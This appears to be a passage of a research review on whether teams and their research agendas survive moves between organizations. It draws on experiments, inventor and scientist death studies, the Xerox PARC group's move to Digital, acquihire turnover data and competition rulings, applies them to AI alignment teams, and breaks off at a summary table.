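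It contradicts Cohen and Bacdayan less than it may seem to. A paper boat takes a few folds, and someone in the middle of the line can watch the people on both sides, so a member can learn everyone's part. In the card game, each player's hand is hidden and much of the skill lies in judging what the partner intends. A single person can probably carry a routine to a new group more easily when its parts are few and visible. A standard evaluation of an AI model may be like folding the boat, since a researcher can see the prompts, the code and the scoring. A group's habits for deciding which odd results deserve another week of work are probably more like the card game.

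The difference between 70% and 25% is the more useful result for a host. Every group in this comparison had a newcomer who knew a better method, but most of the groups without a shared identity kept their old one. The experiment cannot show whether newcomers kept quiet among people they regarded as rivals or the groups ignored them. A lab manager would want to know, because encouraging newcomers to speak would not be enough if the group was unreceptive. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the name, the seating and the shared reward, since all three changed together.

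Shared identity seems to have led groups to consider a newcomer's method on its merits. If people had simply copied anyone they regarded as one of their own, groups with a shared identity should also have adopted the 12-fold method when a newcomer brought it. According to *knowledge transfer*, Kane's research page, psychologists had mostly thought that shared identity leads people to adopt their own group's opinions blindly, and the boat results count against that view.

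The benefit to output was less clear. Groups with a shared identity improved more when the newcomer brought the better method than the worse one, but the differences were small. Learning a new method takes time, so a group that switches halfway through a short session makes fewer boats while it learns. A host that judged a new team's methods by its first quarter could underestimate them for the same reason.

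Identity may also affect how much of a routine a person carries to a new group. In *The Microevolution of Routines*, members of groups with a strong sense of identity kept more of the group's routine when they made decisions on their own. Someone from a close-knit team might therefore carry its routine unusually well. But that person may also be slow to identify with the new employer, and in Kane's experiment a weak shared identity prevented adoption.

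A lab could keep a newly hired alignment team together, with its own name and targets, which should protect the team's routine from the lab's existing habits. But this would also resemble the condition in which groups ignored good methods three times out of four. If the lab mixes the newcomers in with everyone else, its other researchers are more likely to learn from them, but the team may lose its separate agenda. For the agenda to survive, only the team itself has to carry on, so a lab that cares mainly about the agenda might accept some isolation.

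### What students and short tasks leave out

People who finish a boat, get a radio working or solve a hand of cards can tell within minutes how well they did, but researchers usually can't. Kane's groups could reject the worse method because it was fairly obviously worse. Researchers at a host may have no comparable way to judge a new team's rule that nobody believes a result until a second person has reproduced it from scratch. The rule slows every project, and its benefit is errors that never get published. When merit is this hard to see, a host could well reject a good routine or adopt a bad one, so the near-perfect record of Kane's groups in refusing worse methods offers little reassurance.

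The experiments also involve only operating routines. The experimenter chose the task, the reward and the members, which higher-order routines would govern in an organization. Nobody had to win a budget, and a student who disliked the newcomer's folding method would never see that person again. The truces that Nelson and Winter described hardly have time to form in these groups. A lab that gives a new team authority over other people's experiments will probably meet more resistance than any of them showed.

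The effects could be larger or smaller among professionals. A team that has worked together for six years presumably has deeper habits than a pair that has played 15 hands of cards, and those habits may be harder to change. Its members also know far more about one another than people who once built a radio together, and they lose more if they separate. But professionals can write things down, ask questions and take months to get used to new colleagues, while Egidi and Narduzzo's players could not speak. The experiments are good evidence that these processes exist, but not that the same percentages would apply in research labs.

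### A football system that spread with its coaches

American football is one of the few settings outside the laboratory where researchers can observe a routine, because every play is public and on film. Aime and colleagues studied the West Coast offence, a system Bill Walsh made famous as coach of the San Francisco 49ers in the 1980s. It relies on short, precisely timed passes. The quarterback takes a set number of steps and throws to a spot, often before the receiver has reached it, so the pass fails if either player is half a second early or late.

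Other teams hired San Francisco's coaches, who took the system with them. Mike Holmgren, who had run the offence there, became head coach of the Green Bay Packers in 1992 and installed the system with entirely different players. San Francisco kept using it too, but Aime and colleagues found that the team's advantage eroded as people who knew the system moved to competitors. Rivals could copy it, and they could also learn to defend against it, which takes much less knowledge.

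Both the coaches and the organization carried the routine. San Francisco kept the system after some of the people who had taught it left, presumably because the remaining coaches, the players and the playbook held enough of it between them. The coaches who left re-created it elsewhere without the players who had performed it. This gives some support to the idea that a few people can transplant a complex routine, provided they understand how all its parts fit together.

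The coaches also had the power to introduce their routines. Kane's newcomers had to persuade a group of equals, whereas a head coach chooses the plays, decides who is on the field and can replace players who don't fit. A coach may also hire familiar assistants, as Holmgren did when he brought colleagues from San Francisco to Green Bay, so a coach's move is often a small lift-out. A senior researcher who joins a lab with authority to hire and set priorities is in a similar position to Holmgren, but one who joins as an ordinary member of an existing team is much more like the person in the middle of the boat line.

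Losing an advantage as San Francisco did matters less in alignment than in football, because a football team gains from a good system only while its opponents cannot match it or stop it. A lab that develops a reliable way to catch deceptive models keeps that method when a rival hires some of its researchers, and the rival's models may become safer too.

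## Scientists and inventors who lose or keep their collaborators

Economists have used early deaths to estimate how much researchers depend on particular collaborators over a whole career. An early death ends a collaboration that both people might otherwise have continued, so it comes close to an experiment nobody can run, in which professional inventors are assigned to partners at random and separated ten years later.

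*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) links patents to tax records for more than 750,000 American inventors and examines what happened to those whose co-inventor died at 60 or younger. It uses "team-specific capital" to mean skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within a particular collaboration, which is close to what the basketball researchers called colleague-specific know-how.

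### Inventors whose co-inventor died

The researchers matched each of 4,714 inventors who died early with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared the co-inventors of the two groups: 14,150 people who had worked with someone who died, and 13,350 who had worked with one of the living matches. The effect of a death is the difference between two changes:

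effect = (change among the bereaved) − (change in the comparison group)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that average annual earnings rise from $170,000 to $175,000 for inventors whose collaborator dies, and from $170,000 to $181,000 for the comparison group. The death has cost the bereaved inventors $6,000 a year, even though they earn more than before.

This design removes most of the selection effect found in research on job moves, because the quality of a collaboration is very unlikely to determine which of its members dies early. Long illnesses that slowed joint work before the death are unlikely to explain the results, because the two groups' earnings and patents followed similar paths until then, and the results held when the researchers excluded deceased inventors who had ever claimed tax deductions for high medical expenses. Some selection remains because inventors choose their co-inventors,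 so the estimates apply to existing teams and not to teams that a manager might put together.

Eight years after a collaborator's death, the surviving inventors earned about 4%, or $7,000 a year, less than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was down 15%. Both losses grew over time, whereas a temporary disruption would have caused a sudden fall and then a recovery. Part of the delay comes from the time it takes to invent something and file for a patent. In technologies where inventors patent quickly, the losses appeared sooner but still lasted.

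An inventor's death hurt co-inventors, but in firms with fewer than 2,000 employees it did not hurt colleagues who had never patented with the deceased. Those colleagues patented slightly more, perhaps because they now had a better chance of promotion and resources. When one co-inventor worked at a university and the other at a company, the survivor lost about as much as survivors did in the whole sample. Most of these inventors kept their employer and lost only a collaborator, unlike the stock analysts who changed banks, so their losses are good evidence that part of a researcher's productivity depends on particular people.

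Many collaborations also continue from one organization to another. Jaravel and colleagues examined teams that had applied for a patent in 2002 and the other patents their members applied for between 1997 and 2007. Of those other patents, 30.4% included another member of the same team. The share was still 21.6% among patents that belonged to a different organization. Some of these inventors may have changed employers together, while others may have kept collaborating while working for separate employers.

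### Talent and shared experience

When a collaborator dies, survivors lose both that person's talent and a working relationship, and it is hard to tell which loss matters more. Survivors' patents fell by about 9% on average in the years after the death, but their patents that did not involve the deceased fell by only about 3%. Most of the loss was therefore joint work that survivors did not replace by working with others. Survivors who had made a larger share of their patents with the deceased also lost more income. Both findings could mean that the relationship was valuable, or more simply that the deceased was very good and some people had relied on them more than others.

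The partner's talent seems to explain part of the loss. When both partners had been in the top quarter of earners, the survivor's annual income fell by about $7,000. Top-quarter survivors who lost a bottom-quarter partner showed no significant loss. If the partnership was valuable only because the two knew how to work together, these survivors should have lost income too. But exceptional talent cannot explain all of the loss, because survivors generally lost income even when the two had earned similar amounts.

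Jaravel and colleagues also asked whether a team's success depends mainly on finding a well-matched partner or on what partners build by working together. If matching matters most, survivors with many inventors in the same technology around them should recover sooner. These survivors did find new co-inventors sooner, but their earnings and patents suffered just as much as other survivors'.

The length of the collaboration mattered much more. For each additional year since the pair had first applied for a patent together, the survivor lost about $980 more in annual earnings. Four more years added about $3,900 to the loss, roughly the size of the average loss over the period after the death. The researchers counted all the years from the first joint application to the death, whether or not the pair was still active, because good pairs keep working together and counting only active years would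 partly measure how good the pair was. They still do not treat this result as causal, since people who began working together early may differ in other ways from people who met late.

Dutch accounting firms also suffered more when they lost partners with more shared years, but those partners' clients could have been the reason. Inventors rarely have such clients, so the results for inventors are stronger evidence that shared experience is valuable in itself. A lab that hires one member of a long-standing pair may quickly find that person a qualified new collaborator and still wait years for the new pair to work as well as the old one.

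A job move usually separates colleagues less than a death does. They can still talk, and some keep publishing together, so these figures may overstate what a team loses when it splits up. But the separation can be nearly complete between competing companies, because employees are not allowed to discuss unpublished work with a rival.

### Lost skills, lost access and lost ideas

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied less equal collaborations in *Superstar Extinction*. They identified 112 eminent academic life scientists who died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active in research, and followed 5,267 of their coauthors on American medical school faculties. They counted the coauthors' papers, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

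After an eminent scientist died, their coauthors' output fell by about 8% compared with that of similar scientists whose eminent coauthor was still alive. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant and showed no sign of reversing, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers tried to work out whether the coauthors had lost the star's skills in a joint project, access to money and contacts, or a supply of ideas. Each explanation implies that a different group of coauthors should suffer most.

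| What coauthors lost | Who should suffer most | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Close and recent collaborators | Slightly larger losses, but no significant difference |
| Access | Former trainees, and coauthors of stars with good connections | No significant difference |
| Ideas | Coauthors who worked on the most similar subjects | Output fell by about 17%, against about 6% for the rest |

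Lost skills probably explain little, because the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years before the death. The evidence favours lost ideas, though not very strongly. Coauthors who worked on subjects similar to the star's lost more than those who did not, but the difference was only just significant. Coauthors of heavily cited stars also seemed to lose more, while coauthors of heavily funded stars did not, which suggests that the star's ideas mattered more than the star's funding. But Azoulay and colleagues could not test every form of access. A star might, for example, have vouched for coauthors with journal editors, which would have helped those in the same subject most.

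These results differ from those for inventors, who lost much more when they had worked closely with the deceased. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that what people gain from a star may not depend much on how closely they work together. That seems plausible, since a biologist might get an idea for several years of experiments from one conversation with an eminent colleague, while two engineers who build devices together need each other every week.

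Most of the coauthors were also outside the star's team. Many ran their own laboratories, and only about 12% worked at the same institution as the star. The study is therefore better evidence about a leader's influence on researchers elsewhere than about what happens within the leader's own group. A leader who changes employer, unlike a scientist who has died, can also keep supplying ideas, at least if the new employer lets them publish.

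### Output and direction

The deaths of inventors and star scientists show that collaborators affect a researcher's output, but whether an alignment agenda survives depends on which questions a group pursues and how it pursues them.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, came closer to measuring the direction of research by following topics instead of people. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They selected papers from each scientist's last five years that listed the scientist as last author, the position biologists give to the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm gathered articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, which the researchers treated as a small subfield. For example, a 1998 paper on spore formation in yeast, from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory in San Francisco, had 72 related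 articles. The researchers compared 3,076 such subfields with 31,142 others built around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

After a star's death, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the expected change in the total is

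0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

This is close to the researchers' direct estimate of 5.2%, which was too imprecise to rule out no change. Research on a subject can evidently continue at the same pace while the people closest to its leader write much less about it.

Many of those collaborators probably turned to other subjects. The coauthors in *Superstar Extinction* lost between 5% and 8% of their total output, far less than the 20.7% drop in the stars' subfields. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different stars and count papers differently. But if collaborators did switch subjects, a study of total output alone would miss most of what changed.

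Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but they drew on newer research and work from outside the subfield, and mostly did not build on the star's papers. Their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Because the approach to these questions changed, many of these stars' agendas might have failed the test of agenda survival, even though their subjects did well. However, citations are an imperfect guide to methods, since a newcomer can use a standard technique without citing the star who made it popular.

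Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that review federal grant applications, and only three had edited journals, so few could have blocked newcomers directly. The growth was also concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star.

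Outsiders seemed to enter less readily where the remaining scientists often wrote papers together, or where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a close group with secure resources can keep a subject on course after losing its leader. If so, a lab that loses the head of its alignment group but keeps the other members and their budget has a reasonable chance of continuing the group's research agenda.

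The researchers doubt that their results apply where scientists need expensive, specialized equipment, because the rules for using it probably favour insiders. They also leave open whether the results apply to industrial research. Both cautions apply to AI labs. An outsider can take up yeast research without the late star's permission, but studying an unreleased AI model requires access from the company that built it. Managers can also end a line of work by reassigning the group's computing time, even if outsiders would have liked to continue it.

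### Stars who changed institutions

*The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) tests whether people near a scientist's old institution keep using the scientist's published papers after the scientist moves away. Of the 9,483 elite American life scientists in the sample, 2,894 moved to another institution at least 50 miles away between 1975 and 2004.

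Moving may change the quality of a scientist's work, so the researchers focused on papers and patents from before the move. They matched each one with a similar paper or patent by a scientist who did not move, then counted later citations from the area around each institution.

| Citations to earlier work | Near the old institution | Near the new institution |
|---|---|---|
| From papers to papers | No significant change | Rose |
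| From patents to papers | Fell slightly | No significant change |
| From patents to patents | Fell | Rose |

Academics near the old institution evidently did not need the author nearby to keep using the work. Industrial inventors seem to depend more on personal contact, since companies account for more than 80% of the citations in patents. They learned less from the written record than academics did.

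The rise in citations near the new institution is harder to interpret. Citations from other papers there were already increasing two years before the move, probably because institutions recruit people whose work they know. The increase became steeper after the move, which suggests that the newcomers also drew attention to their old work.

Citations show that people still use a result, but not that anyone at the old institution has continued the research behind it. Azoulay and colleagues note that life scientists must move entire laboratories, not just books and computers, but their comparisons do not separate stars who brought their group from stars who arrived alone. Neither this study nor the three based on deaths follows laboratory groups that relocated together. As a result, none of the four compares research groups that moved whole with similar groups that moved in pieces, which would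 tell us the most about an alignment team.

### From Xerox PARC to Digital

A case from the history of computing can at least illustrate such a move. In the 1970s, the Computer Science Laboratory at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) developed the Alto, an early personal computer with a graphical display, and researchers at PARC invented Ethernet to connect such machines. Robert Taylor, who ran the laboratory, resigned in September 1983 after a conflict with PARC's director, William Spencer. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, hired him to start the Systems Research Center, a laboratory in Palo Alto that opened in 1984.

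More than a dozen of Taylor's researchers followed him, including Butler Lampson and Charles Thacker, who had led the work on the Alto. Andrew Birrell, Roy Levin and Michael Schroeder also came. At PARC, the three had helped build Grapevine, an email system that ran across many networked computers.

At PARC, the group had a distinctive practice of building computers and software for its own daily work, so its members soon found out what was wrong with a design. They continued this practice at Digital. Thacker and his colleagues designed the Firefly, a workstation in which several processors shared one memory, and the laboratory's researchers used it as their everyday machine.

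Some technical ideas also carried over from PARC. Birrell and Bruce Nelson had built a system there for remote procedure calls, which let a program on one computer use a procedure on another almost as if both were on the same machine. The Firefly's software used the same technique. Schroeder later analysed the performance of remote procedure calls on the Firefly with Michael Burrows, who had not worked at PARC, so by then the research no longer depended only on the people who had moved.

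The group's tools changed more than its way of working. At PARC, the group had written its programs in Xerox's own languages, Mesa and Cedar, for Xerox's own machines. At Digital, the researchers extended a published language, Modula-2, with features they had valued in Cedar, such as automatic recovery of unused memory. They built the Firefly around Digital's processors and made it run programs written for Digital's version of Unix. The laboratory also broadened its interests by hiring people from elsewhere, such as Leslie Lamport, a theorist of distributed computing who arrived in 1985.

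This agenda would pass the two-year test, because in 1986 a staffed group was still studying networked personal computing by building systems and using them in its own work. The laboratory later contributed considerably to computing, though the results for Digital were mixed. It helped develop the programming language Modula-3, which influenced several later languages, and its researchers contributed to AltaVista, Digital's 1995 web search engine. Compaq bought Digital in 1998, and the laboratory became part of Hewlett-Packard's research organization after Hewlett-Packard bought Compaq in 2002. By then Lampson and Thacker had moved to Microsoft, and Levin and Schroeder had helped start a new Microsoft laboratory in Silicon Valley.

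Xerox kept its Computer Science Laboratory and hired new people. In the late 1980s, under Mark Weiser, the laboratory became known for research on ubiquitous computing, the idea of spreading many small computers through a building instead of putting one on each desk. The laboratory had taken a different direction, while much of the old one continued at the team's new employer. This is roughly what one would expect if the team had taken its research agenda with it.

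Several other explanations fit equally well. Taylor had selected many of these researchers and managed them at both companies, so the practice may have depended on him. Digital gave the group its own laboratory, money and considerable freedom, and Taylor might have failed with the same people at a company that wanted a product within a year. Networked workstations were also becoming a major business in the 1980s, so similar researchers might have studied them wherever they worked.

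People who left PARC separately could also take a good deal of knowledge with them. Charles Simonyi, who had helped write the Bravo text editor for the Alto, joined Microsoft in 1981 and led the early development of Word, which drew on Bravo's ideas. But Simonyi was building a product, so he did not need to re-create the laboratory that had produced Bravo.

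## Start-up teams absorbed by larger companies

Digital gave Robert Taylor's researchers a new laboratory, so they hardly had to adapt to anyone else's way of working. Teams that join an established company usually have to, and the largest body of evidence on what happens to them comes from start-ups bought by larger companies.

An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly for its staff. The buyer may drop the start-up's product. In *Organizational Mismatch* (2020), Kim gives two reasons for buying a whole team. Its members have already learned to work together, and outsiders often can't tell which of them made it successful. By buying everyone, a company gets the best people without having to identify them, though it gets the weaker ones too.

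In a recent variant, a large company hires many of a start-up's people and licenses its technology, while the start-up stays independent. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in 2024, and Google made a similar deal with Character.AI. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq talent grab* (2025), companies do this mainly to avoid scrutiny from competition regulators. The chipmaker Nvidia has since made such deals frequently. In August 2026, it agreed to pay the start-up Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence and to offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff, according to Dina's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026).

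These deals differ in how much of a team they move. Inflection's best-known founder left with most of the staff, whereas Poolside's three founders stayed behind. The 109 people who received offers from Nvidia may have worked closely together, but they would arrive without the founders who had led them.

### Who stays after an acquisition

Kim used US census records to follow the staff of 3,700 high-tech start-ups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. The typical start-up had about 40 employees and the typical buyer about 1,900. Kim compared the acquired workers with regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year. He left out founders and other early staff, who may have had a say in the sale, and anyone who spent less than two quarters with the buyer.

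In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of acquired workers left, compared with 12% of ordinary hires. The gap was much the same when Kim matched the two groups on earnings, age and gender. The matched sample had about 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million ordinary hires. In the table, the figures for acquired workers are the sum of the other two columns.

| Years after the acquisition | Ordinary hires who had left | Estimated gap | Acquired workers who had left |
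|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.8% | 21.7 points | 32.5% |
| Two | 35.0% | 13.6 points | 48.6% |
| Three | 51.7% | 9.0 points | 60.7% |

The difference comes entirely from the first year. Among workers who stayed through that year, about 42% of the acquired workers and about 46% of the ordinary hires left over the next two years. Kim infers that people find out fairly quickly whether a new employer suits them.

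Kim argues that the early departures happen because acquired workers did not choose their new employer. Someone who applies to a large company has presumably weighed its bureaucracy against its pay, but a programmer at a start-up may learn of the sale only when the founders announce it, and may have joined the start-up to avoid working for a company like the buyer. One former start-up employee told Kim that the buyer's "internal processes, language, and rules took months to learn".

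To test this, Kim looked at where each company's earlier leavers had gone. He counted a mismatch when a larger share of leavers had gone to young companies from the worker's previous employer than from the buyer. If choice matters, a mismatch should lead more acquired workers to leave, since they could not avoid it, but have little effect on ordinary hires, who accepted it. As predicted, a mismatch raised first-year departures by about eight percentage points more among acquired workers than among ordinary hires, for whom it made almost no difference.

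Mismatch still explains only part of the gap. About 56% of acquired workers had one, so it accounts for roughly

0.56 × 8.1 ≈ 4.5 points

of the first-year gap of 21.7, or about a fifth. By the third year it accounts for about half of a much smaller gap. Most of the early departures must have other causes, which could include kinds of poor fit that Kim's measure misses.

The departures could also include dismissals, which the census records do not distinguish from resignations. Kim found that acquired workers who left were not noticeably more likely to become unemployed than other leavers. Turnover was also no higher at start-ups with patents, where a buyer might have wanted the technology but not the people. The unemployment comparison is rather weak evidence against dismissals, because a good engineer who loses a job in a growing industry can find another one quickly.

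Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, used more than 30 million résumés to match each employee of an acquired venture-backed start-up with a similar person whom the same buyer hired directly that year. The acquired employees left at a much higher rate, and the difference was larger for senior staff and people with advanced degrees. Departures were most common in critical executive, technical, business development and sales roles. This is worrying for a lab that buys a research start-up, since many of the start-up's staff would be senior, technical and highly educated.

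Kim's estimates imply that two years after an acquisition, acquired workers in the top quarter of the buyer's pay scale were about two percentage points less likely to have left than other acquired workers. High earners are normally less likely to leave a job, and being acquired only weakened that tendency. Kim writes of a disproportionate exodus of high earners, which sounds more alarming than his evidence.

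### Teams that chose to move

A voluntary lift-out should lose fewer people in its first year than an acquired team if Kim is right that people are less likely to leave an employer they chose. Members of a lift-out can learn about the host, compare it with other offers and refuse to go. They may still find it bureaucratic, but ordinary hires who made the same kind of move were no more likely to leave because of it. Evidence from Brazil also supports the prediction, since founders' former coworkers were less likely than other recruits to quit a new firm early.

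Acquihires and lift-outs also differ financially. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Toby Stuart explains that acquired employees have usually held shares in their start-up, and that the payout from its sale can make it easier for them to leave the acquirer. A lift-out involves no such sale, and its members may give up shares at the donor and depend on the host to replace those shares.

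Not everyone in a lift-out chooses freely. A junior researcher whose manager and closest colleagues are all leaving may go with them because staying would mean working without them. Similarly, in deals that combine hiring with a licence, each person may decline the offer, but declining can mean staying at a company that has lost most of its staff.

In the published version of Kim's research, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), acquired workers' turnover was closer to that of ordinary hires if the workers had been at the start-up longer, its founders stayed, or the buyer kept it structurally separate. A lift-out could meet all three conditions if a long-standing group arrived with its leader and got its own unit. However, buyers may be more willing to keep a start-up separate when it is already doing well, so separation may not be what kept people there.

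Even ordinary turnover can break up a small team. At the two-year rates in the table, an average of 2.6 out of five acquired workers would remain, compared with 3.3 out of five ordinary hires. If people left independently, the chance that all five remained would be about 4% for the acquired workers and 12% for the ordinary hires. Departures tend to cluster, which makes it more likely both that everyone stays and that everyone leaves. A team that moves intact will usually need to recruit within two years to keep its size. It then becomes a mix of old and new members, the kind of group that did poorly in the laboratory when old members kept to their previous division of knowledge.

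People who leave the buyer may also take the start-up's unfinished ideas with them. Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, argues that a buyer may not prioritize acquired employees' ideas, and finds that acquisitions substantially increase the rate at which those employees start companies. An agenda could therefore end at the buyer but continue at a third organization, and anyone who checked only the buyer would record it as lost.

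### How closely to integrate the team

A buyer must decide whether to merge the start-up into its own departments, which researchers call structural integration, or run it as a separate unit. Integration gives the start-up's engineers easier access to the buyer's tools, specialists and sales staff. It also replaces their managers and schedules, and often the working habits that made the start-up worth buying.

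Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006), in *Organizing for Innovation*, studied this conflict between coordination and autonomy in purchases of small technology companies. Integration made new products less likely immediately after the acquisition, whatever the company's history, and also when the company had not launched a product before the sale. The harm disappeared as the acquired company produced more innovations.

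A likely reason is that engineers at a company with a product on the market know what they are building and can tell the buyer's departments what they need. Before the first launch, engineers are still deciding what to build, and they may rely on quick conversations with colleagues who understand their half-formed ideas. A new reporting line can interrupt those conversations when the team has little else to guide it.

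According to a summary by Penn State's Smeal College of Business, buyers should not integrate a start-up gradually, and they should avoid moving it from autonomy to integration during the most exploratory phases of its work. The summary also claims that immediate integration improves a start-up's innovation in the longer term, which is a stronger claim than that the early harm goes away. An alignment team that has just begun a new line of research resembles a start-up without a product more than one preparing its third release. If the comparison holds, a lab should let the team get its first results before changing whom it reports to.

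In *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core*, Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick (2006) examined the patent applications of 3,933 inventors whose pharmaceutical companies had been acquired. They found that integrating the companies generally hurt the inventors' productivity, and that the drop was most severe for those who lost the most social status and centrality in the combined company.

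Before a merger, a chemist may have 40 colleagues who consult her before starting an experiment. Afterward, she may be one of several hundred, with a manager who has never heard of her. She has the same skills and perhaps the same bench, but fewer people bring her problems or act on her suggestions. If her output drops, the cause could be lost motivation, lost information or both. In a lift-out, integration may therefore harm the leader most, since the leader had the most standing to lose.

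Patent counts can exaggerate the productivity lost after an acquisition. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) notes that most earlier research found lower productivity after mergers, but also that some inventors move to roles that produce no patents. An inventor who stops patenting because she has become a research manager is not necessarily less useful. But her old line of research may have lost its main author, so her change of role could threaten its survival as much as a resignation would.

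Some acquired teams can coordinate with the buyer while remaining a separate unit. In *Integrating Acquired Capabilities* (2009), Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri find that buyers tend to integrate when the two companies' work is interdependent, but that existing common ground can make integration less necessary. Alignment researchers often read the same papers and use similar software, which gives them some common ground with colleagues at another lab. But they depend heavily on the host lab for computing time and access to models, so the lab would still have to decide how to provide them.

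Karim, Boyacıoğlu and Özdemir (2023) found in *Acqui-hires* that buyers tended to keep a start-up's team together, and give its founder a high-status position, when the team had disruptive know-how. Buyers were more likely to disperse other teams. Founders tended to leave prematurely when the treatment did not suit the know-how, for example when a buyer dispersed a team with disruptive know-how. Teams that stayed together still joined one of the buyer's existing business units, so they worked alongside new people and probably had new priorities.

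Experience seems to help buyers keep the staff they acquire. Kim found that companies that bought several start-ups got no better at avoiding mismatched ones but lost fewer of their staff. Each earlier purchase reduced the departures associated with a mismatch by about 0.9 percentage points, enough to cancel the effect after about four purchases. A lab that has never taken in an outside team may handle its first one badly.

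### When two groups use different words

Good will on both sides may not prevent a drop in performance. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, created small "firms" in a laboratory and then merged them. Each firm had a manager and an employee with copies of the same 16 photographs of offices. The manager described eight of them in a given order for the employee to pick out, and the pair earned more if they finished quickly.

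At first the descriptions were long because the offices looked alike. With practice, each pair developed its own shorthand. One pair might call a photograph "the tall plant" and another might call it "the meeting", because each had happened to notice a different detail. Both codes worked equally well, but neither pair would have understood the other's.

Weber and Camerer then had the manager of one firm work with the employees of both. Performance fell, as the researchers had expected. The participants had predicted that the merged firm would do better than it did, and they blamed the decrease on members of the other firm rather than on the two firms' conflicting habits. The newcomers were as able as before, but they had to learn a code that their new colleagues now used without noticing.

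Research groups have private codes too. One alignment team might call a result "robust" if it holds when the prompts are reworded, while another might mean that it holds across several models. The two could agree in a meeting that a result is robust and discover months later that they meant different things. By then, each might have decided that the other was careless, and a manager who believed them could break up a team over what was only a difference in vocabulary.

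The experiment moved one employee into another firm, so it resembles a solo hire more than a lift-out. A team that arrives whole can keep using its code internally and needs to translate only when it deals with the rest of the host. That is an advantage of autonomy, but it also gives the members less reason to learn the host's language.

### A hired team as a business

In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether hiring a team could amount to buying a business. That March, Microsoft had hired nearly all of Inflection's staff, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, according to City AM's *CMA clears Microsoft and Inflection AI partnership after merger ruling*. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection remained a separate company, so Microsoft could argue that no merger had taken place.

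Under UK law, a merger requires two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* explains that an enterprise need not be a legal entity. Staff and their knowledge can count as one if they allow some line of the business to continue. The CMA therefore examined whether what Microsoft had obtained provided some economic continuity with Inflection's earlier activities.

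The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop AI models and chatbots, and that the deal counted as a merger. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft's Inflection AI Staff Hiring* quotes the CMA's view that taking on a team with relevant know-how, "even without further assets", may fall within its powers. The CMA's guidance had already allowed for this, but the law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not considered such an acquihire before. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. CRA's *CMA clear Microsoft's hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review* gives as reasons the degree of competition among model developers and the CMA's finding that Inflection was not a significant constraint on its rivals.

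The CMA's test resembles the question of who or what carries a routine, because it depends on whether an activity can continue once certain people and assets have moved. The CMA found that the activity had moved with the team, even though the company remained. But Microsoft had a licence as well as the staff, so the decision does not establish that the people alone would have been enough. The CMA was also judging what the team could do at Microsoft, and a new employer can ask a team that is able to build one chatbot to build a different one, or something else entirely.

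### Essential AI at Nvidia

In June 2026, Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, a start-up led by Ashish Vaswani. Vaswani co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. The reporter Goldman (2026) wrote that he and other team members had joined the group that develops Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models.

In *Nvidia acquires Essential AI team including Transformer coauthor Ashish Vaswani*, Goldman gives two possible motives for the deal besides the team's skills. Essential AI may have had trouble raising money, and Nvidia may have wanted to take the team away from its competitor AMD. AMD was an early investor in Essential AI, which relied on AMD's chips.

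If the host took on the team partly to keep it from a rival, the team's position could be less secure. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models two rivals, either of which can buy a start-up from an unrelated market. One may buy it even at an apparent loss to keep the staff from the other. In the model, this can put people where they are less useful and make their jobs less stable. A host that buys a start-up for this reason gets the full benefit as soon as its rival can no longer hire the team, and then has little reason to support what the team was working on.

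The Essential AI team joined an established group with its own plans. According to Puranam and colleagues' findings, that is a difficult start for people whose work is still exploratory. It would help to know how many members moved, whether they still work together, and how much say Vaswani has over Nemotron's direction. If he has enough authority to bring Essential AI's methods into the larger group, those methods could survive even if his old team breaks up.

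A prominent leader may also leave the larger company. In 2024, Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer, another co-author of the Transformer paper, and part of his Character.AI team. Less than two years later, in June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

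## What the cases share and what they predict for an alignment team

People who move with colleagues often do better than people who move alone, but the studies that found this differ widely in whom they followed and what they measured.

| Setting | Who moved | Host | Outcome measured | Routine observed? | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street banks | Star analysts, alone or with colleagues | Established banks | Clients' ranking | No | Stars who stayed | Solo movers declined for years; team movers showed no significant decline |
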